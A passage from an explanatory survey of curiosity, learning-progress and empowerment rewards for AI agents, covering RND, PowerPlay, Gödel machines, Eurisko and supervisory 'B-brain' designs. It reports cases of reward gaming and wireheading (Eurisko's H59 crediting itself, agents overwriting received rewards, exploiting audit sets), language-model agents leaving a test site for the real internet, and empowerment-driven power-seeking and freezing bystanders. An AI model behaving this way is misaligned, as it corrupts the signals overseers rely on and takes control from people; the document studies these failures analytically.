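With 256 equally likely patterns on the screen in Room 1, even a perfect predictor averages 8 bits of error per pattern, so an agent rewarded for prediction error receives 8 bits per step forever. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800 bits. The panel gives much less reward. If the predictor starts by giving each of 16 possible results the same probability, the first press of each setting produces 4 bits of surprise and later presses produce none, for a total of 64 bits before discounting.

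A learning-progress agent also gets 64 bits from the panel, because pressing a setting once teaches it what that setting does. (This ignores the size of the predictor, which doesn't change if it is a fixed-size neural network.) But the agent gets almost nothing from the screen. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a limit on the reward from noise. If the predictor starts at an average of 9 bits per pattern, it can improve by at most 1 bit per pattern, since no predictor can average below 8. Darkness gives no reward either, because the agent soon predicts it perfectly.

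The agent therefore tries the panel's 16 settings and moves to the workshop, where it stays as long as there are puzzles it can learn from. It has no reason to keep solving a kind of puzzle it has mastered. A designer who wants the puzzles solved has to add an external reward, which makes the terminal attractive again. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) explains that the design includes a separate reward optimiser. Even without an external reward, that optimiser has the same reason as AIXI to overwrite the number it receives if it can.

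### Deep-learning tests in 2018

Prediction error is much easier to compute than learning progress, and researchers tested it on a large scale first. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with no external reward. One network turned each image into a short list of features. Another predicted the features of the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and the squared error was the reward. The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

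The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned by guessing which action led from one image to the next, and in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network. In some games they did worse than random play. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, curiosity led the agent to play well because unusual brick patterns are hard to predict and losing restores the familiar wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works partly because game designers lay out their games to keep showing players something new.

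The noisy TV problem had not appeared in the games, so the researchers built a maze of nine rooms to demonstrate it. An agent rewarded only for reaching the farthest room never found it. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

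Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to keep the simplicity of prediction error without the attraction to noise. They distinguish four causes of high error: the predictor has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training has failed to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates something new. In their method, RND, a target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. This removes the second cause, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the third, because the second network can represent that output.

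The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most runs used about two billion frames.

| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| RND bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| No exploration bonus | 2,497 |
| Bonus for errors in predicting what happens next | 400 |

The agent in the last row ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door. RND avoided this loop but had a milder one. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, the agent often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent rarely survived in them for long. RND also failed at long-term planning. To finish the first level,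 a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, but the agent usually spent them on earlier doors that gave an immediate reward.

RND's reward for watching the screen in Room 1 would fade as its predictor learned the target's output for each of the 256 patterns. A screen whose patterns never repeated would be harder for RND, because the predictor would have to generalise to new ones.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) builds on random network distillation (RND) but also trains the target network. It got its best result on Montezuma's Revenge when the predictor had three more layers than the target. By 2026, researchers were using prediction error and RND mainly as baselines for rewards based on learning progress or information gain.

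### Why progress is hard to measure

To compute Schmidhuber's reward exactly, an agent has to run two compressors over everything it has ever seen. If it does this after every observation for a million steps, it makes about 10¹² predictions. Schmidhuber lets the compressor run separately and deliver its rewards late, but then the agent has to work out which of its past actions led to them. The rewards also shrink as the agent learns, and standard reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy under those conditions.

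Progress that starts slowly causes more trouble. Suppose a hard kind of puzzle gives nothing for 200 steps and then 100 bits at once, while an easy kind gives 0.2 bits per step over the same period, or 40 bits in total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the hard puzzles are worth 13.4 and the easy ones 17.3, so the agent chooses the easy ones. With γ = 0.999, the hard puzzles are worth 82 and the easy ones 36, so it chooses the hard ones.

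Patience only helps if the agent expects the 100 bits. After 100 steps without progress, it can't tell a hard subject from noise. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a simple statistical learner can't predict better than chance. His agent loses interest in whatever its experience so far suggests will stay incompressible, and in whatever takes more effort to learn than something else. It will therefore give up on some subjects too early. A designer can reserve a small share of the agent's time for activities it has given up on, but some of that time will be spent on noise.

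Recent work tries to make the measurement cheaper with in-context learning, in which a trained sequence model adapts to the examples in its input without any change to its weights. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, use such a model as the agent's predictor. To measure what an observation taught the model, they hide that observation from its input and check how much worse it predicts everything that came afterwards:

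r = Σ [log P(later observation | full history) − log P(later observation | history with this one hidden)]

Their ideal reward is information gain, the amount an observation reveals about how the environment works. (The repaired knowledge-seeking agent of 2013 uses the same kind of reward.) They prove that expected surprise equals information gain plus the randomness of the observation, which expresses the noisy TV problem as an equation. They also prove that no reward built from finitely many of the model's predictions measures information gain without bias in every environment. This is because one observation can help predict the next without revealing anything about how the environment works. For example, a robot that already knows the whole house learns nothing new about it by seeing that it is in the kitchen, but it can then predict that it will soon see the sink.

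The bias shrinks towards zero over long sequences if each trial depends only on the agent's current choice, as in many scientific experiments. In one of the researchers' tests, the code-breaking game Mastermind, surprise worked about as well as the other rewards when there was no noise. When they added a colour that corrupted the feedback, agents trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while the learning-progress rewards still worked well. The method still needs a predictor trained beforehand on many similar environments, and an agent with a single long life would eventually have too much history to fit in the model's input.

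### Ways to fake progress

Schmidhuber's agent monitors itself mainly by measuring its own improvement. His 1991 design added a second model that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. This second model could learn that noise changed the predictor's weights little in the long run, even though the predictor's targets varied wildly.

An agent can still fake progress if the designer measures it carelessly. Suppose a predictor's error is 3 when it remembers a fact and 5 when it has forgotten it. Relearning the fact then earns a reward of 2 and forgetting it earns −2, so a full cycle earns nothing. But if the designer counts only improvements, as in the bicycle example, the agent can keep forgetting and relearning the same fact forever, earning 2 each time.

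Mittal and Gupta's remedy is to measure signed progress on an audit, a fixed set of test questions that the agent cannot choose, change or train on. If E is the average error on the audit, the rewards add up to

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … = E₀ − E_final

The terms in between cancel, as they do for a potential-based bonus. With a finite sample of questions, the total can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between sample error and true error for any model the agent could reach.

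They tested this on 24 kinds of grid puzzles that a model could learn and 8 that were pure noise. Each reward guided the choice of training material for 5,000 steps, and they repeated each run 20 times.

| Reward | Share of training spent on noise | Accuracy on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audited progress | 21.9% | 0.387 |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 |
| RND | 25.1% | 0.371 |
| None (uniform choice) | 25.0% | 0.376 |
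| Oracle that avoids noise | 0% | 0.391 |

Rewarding audited progress clearly worked better than rewarding prediction error, but the program choosing the material spent only slightly less time on noise than it did under uniform choice. This may be partly because it always reserved some time for every kind of material.

The other experiments show why the audit has to stay sealed. Progress measured on data the agent had chosen itself was about 40 times as large as progress on the audit. When a model trained directly on 24 audit questions, its measured progress was +2.39 while its true progress was −1.50. Even an agent that saw only its scores could exploit a set of 200 questions over 8,000 attempts. Either rounding the scores or using fresh questions stopped this.

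Schmidhuber's formula penalizes forgetting because it covers the agent's whole history, but the agent chooses what goes into that history. In a room full of arbitrary facts, each shown a few times, the agent would keep making real but useless progress. An audit prevents this only because someone has chosen its contents, so the reward is no longer purely intrinsic. The total reward from a fixed audit also can't exceed the starting error minus the lowest possible error, so such an audit can't motivate learning forever.

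### PowerPlay and the Gödel machine

PowerPlay replaces the reward for progress with a test that every new skill must pass. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, has a program search for pairs, each made of a new task and a change to the agent's problem solver. It accepts the first pair for which it can show that

1. the old solver cannot do the new task,
2. the changed solver can, and
3. the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

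The search starts with pairs that are simple and quick to check, so in effect it looks for the simplest task that the agent cannot yet do. The third condition rules out the loop of forgetting and relearning. Doing an old task faster or with less memory also counts as a new task, so Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum gain to prevent an endless series of tiny improvements. Checking old skills may take most of the computing time, so he recommends building the solver from separate modules and retesting only the skills that a change could affect.

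In Room 1, PowerPlay would never accept the task of predicting the next pattern, because no solver can pass the check. But it could accept "answer question 1 with this pattern", then "answer question 2 with that one", and so on. The three conditions require a task to be new and solvable, but they don't require it to be useful. Some language-model agents use a looser version of the same idea, picking tasks by how often they currently solve them.

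The Gödel machine applies a much stricter check to changes in the agent's own program. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that starts with an ordinary learning program and a proof searcher. The agent's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment and the utility it should maximise. The agent may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

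If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later, so it will not make a small improvement when it would do better by waiting. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility. The machine could use the sum of future learning progress as its utility. It would then change its own curiosity only when it could prove that the change would lead to more learning.

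The demand for proof is also the Gödel machine's main weakness. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can't adopt some improvements that would work. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, and a Gödel machine can do the same only if its axioms allow it to prove that good test results mean higher expected utility. The proof also doesn't check whether the utility function is a good one. If utility is external reward, a proof that controlling the terminal would yield more reward is enough to justify a rewrite.

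### Agents that choose their own goals

PowerPlay invents tasks by searching through programs. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose its goals by how much better than expected it will do at them. For a goal g, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state and 0 otherwise, and it learns an estimate V̂ of the value of pursuing g. At each step, the reward prediction error is

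δ = reward + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

This is a different quantity from the errors above, which concerned what the agent would see. It is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus with V̂ as the potential. If the agent holds V̂ fixed while it adds up the discounted errors, the terms cancel and leave

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of its policy for reaching g. Suppose a goal is worth 0.8 and the agent's estimate is 0.2. Then U is 0.6, and the goal is attractive. As the estimate approaches 0.8, U falls to 0 and the agent moves on. An agent that chose goals by V alone would keep choosing whichever goal was easiest to reach.

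Gershman explicitly looks for a measure that avoids such loops and is hard to cheat. An agent that declared every state rewarding would soon expect the reward, so U would be 0. Random outcomes don't help either, since lucky and unlucky errors cancel on average. The agent could try to stay surprised by learning slowly, but Gershman also gives some weight to V, which slow learning would reduce. Choosing the goal is still difficult, because the agent has to guess where V exceeds V̂, although V̂ is its own best estimate of V. As with learning progress, it has to forecast what it will learn.

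### When learning counts as open-ended

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, uses "open-ended learning" for robots that spend long periods acquiring knowledge and skills that may later help with a user's tasks. One way to test such a robot is to let it explore without a goal and then give it tasks it has not seen. Baldassarre also notes that curiosity about a fact, unlike hunger, usually disappears for good once satisfied. An agent motivated only by curiosity therefore needs an environment that keeps supplying new things to learn.

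In 2024, two groups of researchers formally defined a system as open-ended if its output stays novel and learnable to an observer. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can satisfy this without getting better at anything. Their alternative counts only useful information. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

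They work this out for bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a reward while the state stays the same. A panel with 16 settings can't be open-ended, because naming the best setting takes at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An endless row of unrelated levers isn't open-ended either, because the bit-equivalent grows only with the logarithm of time and reaches at most about 10 bits after 1,000 steps.

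Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example has infinitely many switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of them, and each adds its own hidden amount to the reward. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. The agent can always find another useful switch, but it needs information to identify each one. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess drawn from the agent's beliefs, fails here because almost every guess includes infinitely many helpful switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a modified version succeeds, and that a variant of the environment where every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended.

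By this definition, the random screen is worthless however many bits it shows, and so is a room full of arbitrary facts. But which information counts as useful depends on a reward, so the definition can't replace Schmidhuber's signal in an agent that has no other reward.

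## Empowerment: reward for having control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. Mastering something does not reduce it, so an agent whose reward is empowerment would stay at the panel in Room 2, whereas Schmidhuber's agent leaves once it knows what all 16 settings do. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a measure of success for any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and they looked for one quantity that would cover all three.

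### Counting control in bits

Suppose an observer sees the result of an agent's action and tries to work out which action it was. The mutual information between the action A and the next observation S′ is the average number of bits that the result reveals about the action. It is also the number of bits that the action reveals about the result:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the current state and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome, so 16 equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 4 bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome remains for someone who knows the action. An agent therefore has control only if it can bring about different outcomes and each action has a fairly predictable result. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example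 of an agent that has no control because its hundred actions all lead to the same observation.

Empowerment is the highest mutual information that the agent could achieve by any way of choosing its actions:

E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s)

In the building with four rooms, the numbers for a single step are:

| Room | Variety of outcomes | Unpredictability given the action | Empowerment |
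|---|---|---|---|
| 1: random screen | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| 2: panel | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| 3: workshop, at first | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The noisy TV problem disappears because the agent has no influence over the screen, but the panel creates a similar problem. With γ = 0.99, staying at the panel is worth 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 bits, while the workshop at its initial level is worth 200. Because E(s) depends on what the agent could do, the agent can earn this reward by standing in front of the panel forever without pressing anything.

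The workshop may become more attractive as the agent gets better at puzzles. If it learned to bring about 32 different results there, it would have 5 bits of control, and the move would be worthwhile if the learning took no more than about 40 steps. But the agent would have to foresee this, and it gets no practice at puzzles while it stays in Room 2. Strictly speaking, empowerment counts every result that the agent's actions could produce, whether or not it knows how to produce them, but a real agent has to estimate its empowerment from what it has learned so far.

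The terminal in Room 4 gives the agent little control over what it sees, but if the terminal can overwrite the number that the agent's learning process receives, the agent has as much incentive to use it as AIXI did. A delusion box could be worse than any of the rooms because it gives the agent enormous control over its observations by letting it choose them.

### Looking several steps ahead

The original definition covers sequences of n actions and the observation that follows the last one. In one example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an infinite grid can move to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't see the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93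 bits.

They also suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment drops to zero. An agent that looks far enough ahead then has a reason to avoid predators, even though nobody programmed it to fear them.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a survey of such rewards, gives an example in which looking one step ahead is not enough. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It sees no change after the first choice. After the second, it sees a 1 if the two choices were different and a 0 if they were the same.

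The first choice has no visible effect, so its one-step empowerment is 0. If the first choice was random and the agent has forgotten it, the second choice gives no control either, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever way the agent sets the second switch. Over two steps, however, the agent can decide whether the lamp ends up on, which is 1 bit of control. (An agent that remembers its first choice also has this bit at the second step.)

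Longer horizons quickly become expensive. With 17 possible actions, there are about 2 trillion sequences of ten steps.

### Estimating control by guessing the action

Mutual information is symmetrical, so an agent can also compute it from the actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This suggests a practical method. A neural network q, called an inverse model, sees the states before and after an action and guesses what the action was. The agent then receives

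r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which its policy chose that action. Suppose the agent presses all 16 settings on the panel equally often. Each has a probability of 1/16, and the result gives the setting away, so r = 0 − (−4) = 4 bits. If it presses 16 buttons in front of the random screen, the pattern tells the inverse model nothing. Its best guess is still 1/16 for each button, and r = 0.

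On average this reward can't exceed the true empowerment, so a poor inverse model makes the agent underestimate its control. Belikov points out that guessing the action is usually much easier than predicting the next state, since few actions could have led from one given state to another. The estimate counts only the control the agent exercises, so this version of the agent would press settings at random instead of standing idle.

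When actions are continuous, the reward can grow without limit. If a robot could set its arm to an exact angle and read that angle back without error, a single movement would carry unlimited information. The robot could also raise its reward just by making bigger movements. To prevent this, Belikov limits the range of movement and adds some noise.

### Toys, notebooks and empty messages

Belikov compares the attraction of a switch with many settings to that of computer games, which also give immediate and predictable feedback. The agent can make a toy out of almost anything that keeps a record of its actions.

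In one example, a dealer turns over random red and black cards, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. The stack of cards at the end shows what the robot did, so an inverse model can recover every wave. Ten cards seem to give the robot 10 bits of control, although the cards determined its waves. A stricter reward counts only choices that the robot's observations did not already determine, so copying the cards earns nothing. But if the robot also has a notebook, its best plan under the stricter reward is to fill it with random symbols, and with 16 possible symbols, ten entries give 40 bits.

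Two agents can also get this reward by echoing each other. One sends a random message, and the other always sends it back. The sender fully controls the reply, which nobody could have predicted without knowing the message. With 32 possible messages, each agent can get 5 bits per exchange, more than the panel offers, without telling the other anything useful.

Methods that reward an agent for having many distinguishable skills have a similar weakness. An agent in the middle of a disc can assign each skill a slightly different direction and move only a tiny distance. If the program that identifies the skills is precise enough to tell these movements apart, the agent can earn the reward while staying near the centre.

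The basic design has no way to detect these loops, because the inverse model tests only whether actions have identifiable results, and the symbols in the notebook pass that test perfectly.

### An energy budget

To keep the agent from staying at the toy, Belikov proposes that every action use energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become noisy or some of its actions stop working, so outcomes become less predictable and empowerment falls. Food or a charging station restores the energy, so the agent has a reason to leave the toy and recharge even though, unlike an agent with bodily drives, it gets no direct reward for eating.

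In the four rooms, this would get the agent away from the panel but not necessarily into the workshop. If half of a tired agent's actions have a random result, its control falls from 4 bits to about 1.2 at the panel and from 2 bits to about 0.5 in the workshop. The agent should therefore find a charger and then go back to the panel. If solved puzzles were the only source of energy, it would solve just enough of them to keep returning to the panel. If a puzzle took 10 steps and restored enough energy for 100 steps, the agent could spend 90% of its time at the panel.

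Other agents might also limit how long an agent stays at a toy, by disturbing the toy or competing for it. Belikov expects this to fail if the other agents behave predictably, or if the agents divide the territory so that each has its own toy. An energy limit fits some environments better than others. It is natural in a simulation of predators and prey, where Belikov proposes to test it. The experiment would compare how long agents spend at a toy when low energy affects their movement and when it doesn't.

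### Rewards that fade

According to Belikov, all information-based rewards have this trap, and it probably can't be removed inside the agent. That is too pessimistic for a toy that never changes, because learning progress is an information-based reward and gives at most 64 bits for the panel before it runs out.

Belikov supports the broader claim with a fair die. An agent learns from each throw which of six faces came up, so if it is rewarded for information gain, it gets log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits every time. That information is about the current state of the world, which changes with each throw. But the agent eventually has nothing more to learn about how the die works, because after enough throws it knows that the die is fair.

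The empowerment reward could fade in the same way if the designer rewarded increases in learned control instead of its level. The agent would earn 4 bits once from the panel, and more from the workshop whenever it learned to bring about a new result. If losses counted as negative rewards, the agent would still lose reward by dying, but walking in and out of Room 2 would earn nothing overall, because the gains and losses would cancel as they do when an agent circles under a potential-based bonus.

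The agent could still waste its time on an endless supply of new but trivial things to control, and if the supply ran out, it would have no reason to do anything in particular. Belikov argues more convincingly here that open-ended learning needs an environment that keeps producing new challenges.

### Experiments with learned agents

Most experiments on empowerment have used small worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the agent has 17 actions and each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. Their method trains one policy to perform many skills instead of listing sequences of actions, and a classifier predicts from the agent's later state which skill it used. Estimated empowerment at a starting point is higher when the classifier can distinguish more of the skills used from there. A second policy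 receives this estimate as its reward and searches for starting points where it is high.

Early in training, the agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear, and to make and use tools. The researchers did not reward any of this directly. They did, however, rule out some kinds of control in advance by counting only control over the agents' inventory, because otherwise the agents might have learned skills such as lowering their own health.

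*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured empowerment in existing agents without training them to increase it. In a text version of a grid puzzle, removing an agent's written reasoning reduced its empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The paper also tested four language models on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

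The measure also picked out moments when an agent gained access to something. In a modified site where the agent had to find a password, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can.)

Some agents scored highly for useless behaviour. One model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts at the Reddit tasks, which raised its score even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the estimator counted the variety of error messages they got back as control. An agent trained to maximise this score could learn to trigger error messages.

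### Other people's control

Klyubin and colleagues suggested that anyone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control. This advice is worrying for a machine. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the usual argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power as a means to them. It points out that showing power is useful is not enough, because the systems would also have to care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it. An agent rewarded only for empowerment seeks control for its own sake, and nothing else in its reward counts against taking control from people.

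People can also reduce the agent's empowerment by switching it off, and their unpredictable actions make the results of its own actions harder to predict. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that treat one another's actions as noise. In a flock of 125, the agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions. When two agents connected by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, but otherwise the stronger one dominated. The cooperation between equals therefore gives little reassurance about an agent much more capable than the people around it.

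An alternative is to reward an assistant for the control that a person has. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used a rough proxy for this control in programming. They trained a language model to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer would have a real choice. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the other. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent.

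Helping one person can still take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. They counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less control than an assistant acting at random:

| What the assistant can do | Reward for the user's control | Reward for the user's inferred goal |
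|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rewarding the user's control did less damage than rewarding progress towards the user's goal, and the difference was clear when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues think this is because the assistant, when estimating the user's control, already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had little reason to freeze the bystander. Rewarding the user's control still did harm in many grids, sometimes because the assistant left a bystander trapped behind a box when freeing them would not help the user. Rewarding the sum of both people's control increased the bystander's control in 52% of 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

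Even with only one person in the building, an assistant might lead them to the panel, because they would have more bits of control there than in the workshop. The maximum in the definition measures what a person could do, not what they will do, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes explicit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the measure ignores people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. It proposes rewarding people's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want, added up fairly across people and over time. An assistant would still have to estimate what each person can do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that it would know enough about every bystander.

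## Eurisko, MicroPsi and MetaMo: many drives and a supervising process

An agent rewarded only for empowerment can get stuck at the panel in Room 2. Some designs try to prevent this by giving the agent several needs, so that no single activity satisfies it for long. Others add a supervising process that detects problems and intervenes. An early argument for such a supervisor comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976.

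### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding further concepts. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept and heuristic as a record with many fields. One field, Worth, held a rating from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics gained Worth when they proved useful and lost it when they wasted computing time. Other things being equal, Eurisko favored higher-rated heuristics. Credit for a discovery therefore worked much like a reward, and Worth worked much like a learned value.

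Heuristics could also rewrite other heuristics. After a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, Eurisko generalized it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it never turned out to be relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how well they worked, and eventually kept two.

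The program's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles and turned the results into design rules. According to George Johnson's account of the program, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 once Eurisko discovered how easily armour stopped them. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a very different one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit. Lenat didn't mind, since the aim was to win the game and not to learn about real navies.

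One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, also exploited a loophole in the program's ratings. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat, who could not see what made it so good, began to monitor it. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. This was small-scale wireheading, because the rule raised its rating by editing the record the rating was based on. Lenat found this hard to stop, since the rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any ordinary safeguard. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

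Eurisko also wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic happened to be among the first deleted, which Lenat calls lucky. Protecting the rating code might not have helped here, because deleting bad heuristics was part of Eurisko's normal work.

Eurisko had some automatic checks. It recorded how much time and memory each function usually took, so it could notice when it might be in an infinite loop. In simulated battles, it predicted a draw if the two sides' relative strength stayed about the same for several rounds. Neither check would have caught H59, which didn't have to run for long to score well. Lenat was the most effective supervisor. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the first tournament win about 60%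 to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

For decades, outsiders had to rely mostly on such accounts. After Lenat's death, enthusiasts found the program's source code in a Stanford archive, and according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, one of them has run it with almost no changes. Somebody could now test what Eurisko does when nobody removes its bad rules.

### A second brain that watches the first

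Marvin Minsky proposed a more general supervisor in *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. In his proposal, a mind has an A-brain that senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain connected only to the A-brain, which it observes and influences. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A gets lost in detail, B makes it take a broader view. B can also make A remember an activity that B considers good.

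Minsky's B-brain can supervise the A-brain without information about A's goals. He compares it to a management consultant, who can criticise a client's way of working without understanding the client's profession in detail. However, B may interrupt useful work, such as adding up a long column of numbers, because it detects only the same operation being repeated. In the novel *The Turing Option*, which Minsky wrote with Harry Harrison, a programmer fixes a robot's endless loop by instructing its B-brain to keep the A-brain from repeating itself. Taken literally, that instruction would also stop the robot from walking across a room, since walking requires repeated steps.

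Repetition is therefore an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck, as some earlier examples show:

| Activity | Obvious repetition? | Stuck? |
|---|---|---|
| The bird patrols corridors with worms | Yes | No |
| The bird patrols corridors without worms | Yes | Yes |
| The agent practises a difficult skill | Yes | No |
| The agent watches random patterns | Not in what it sees | Yes |
| The agent fills a notebook with random symbols | No | Yes |

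B needs some knowledge of A's goals to distinguish the two kinds of patrol, because it must know whether the bird is finding worms and that worms matter. Minsky's later scheme, in *Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), allows for such knowledge. It stacks six levels, from instinctive and learned reactions through deliberation to three kinds of reflection. The lowest kind of reflection reacts to recent events in the brain, much as B does. The next keeps track of the person's plans, and the highest compares actions with the person's ideals.

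### Noticing a broken expectation

A simpler way for a supervisor to monitor results is to compare them with expectations. Suppose a robot can't see a fence and keeps trying to drive through it. A supervisor that expects forward progress can notice that something is wrong, even if it doesn't know what a fence is. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) takes this example from a robot race, in which operators had to shut down one entrant before its motors burned out. Their metacognitive loop, developed with Don Perlis, notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place.

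They tested the loop on an agent in an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After every step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all actions b available there. They set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, and the agent acted at random 5% of the time. Each time it reached a reward, the experimenters moved it to a random square elsewhere.

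After 10,000 steps, the rewards changed. A mild change swapped rewards of 19 and 21, while the most severe swapped a reward of 10 in one corner with the −10 in the other. The researchers tried 22 changes, ran each 20 times, and measured performance over the next 10,000 steps as a fraction of the best possible average reward.

| Agent | Response after three anomalies | Performance after the change |
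|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | None | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Discards everything it has learned | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | The same, but notices more kinds of anomaly | 0.546 |
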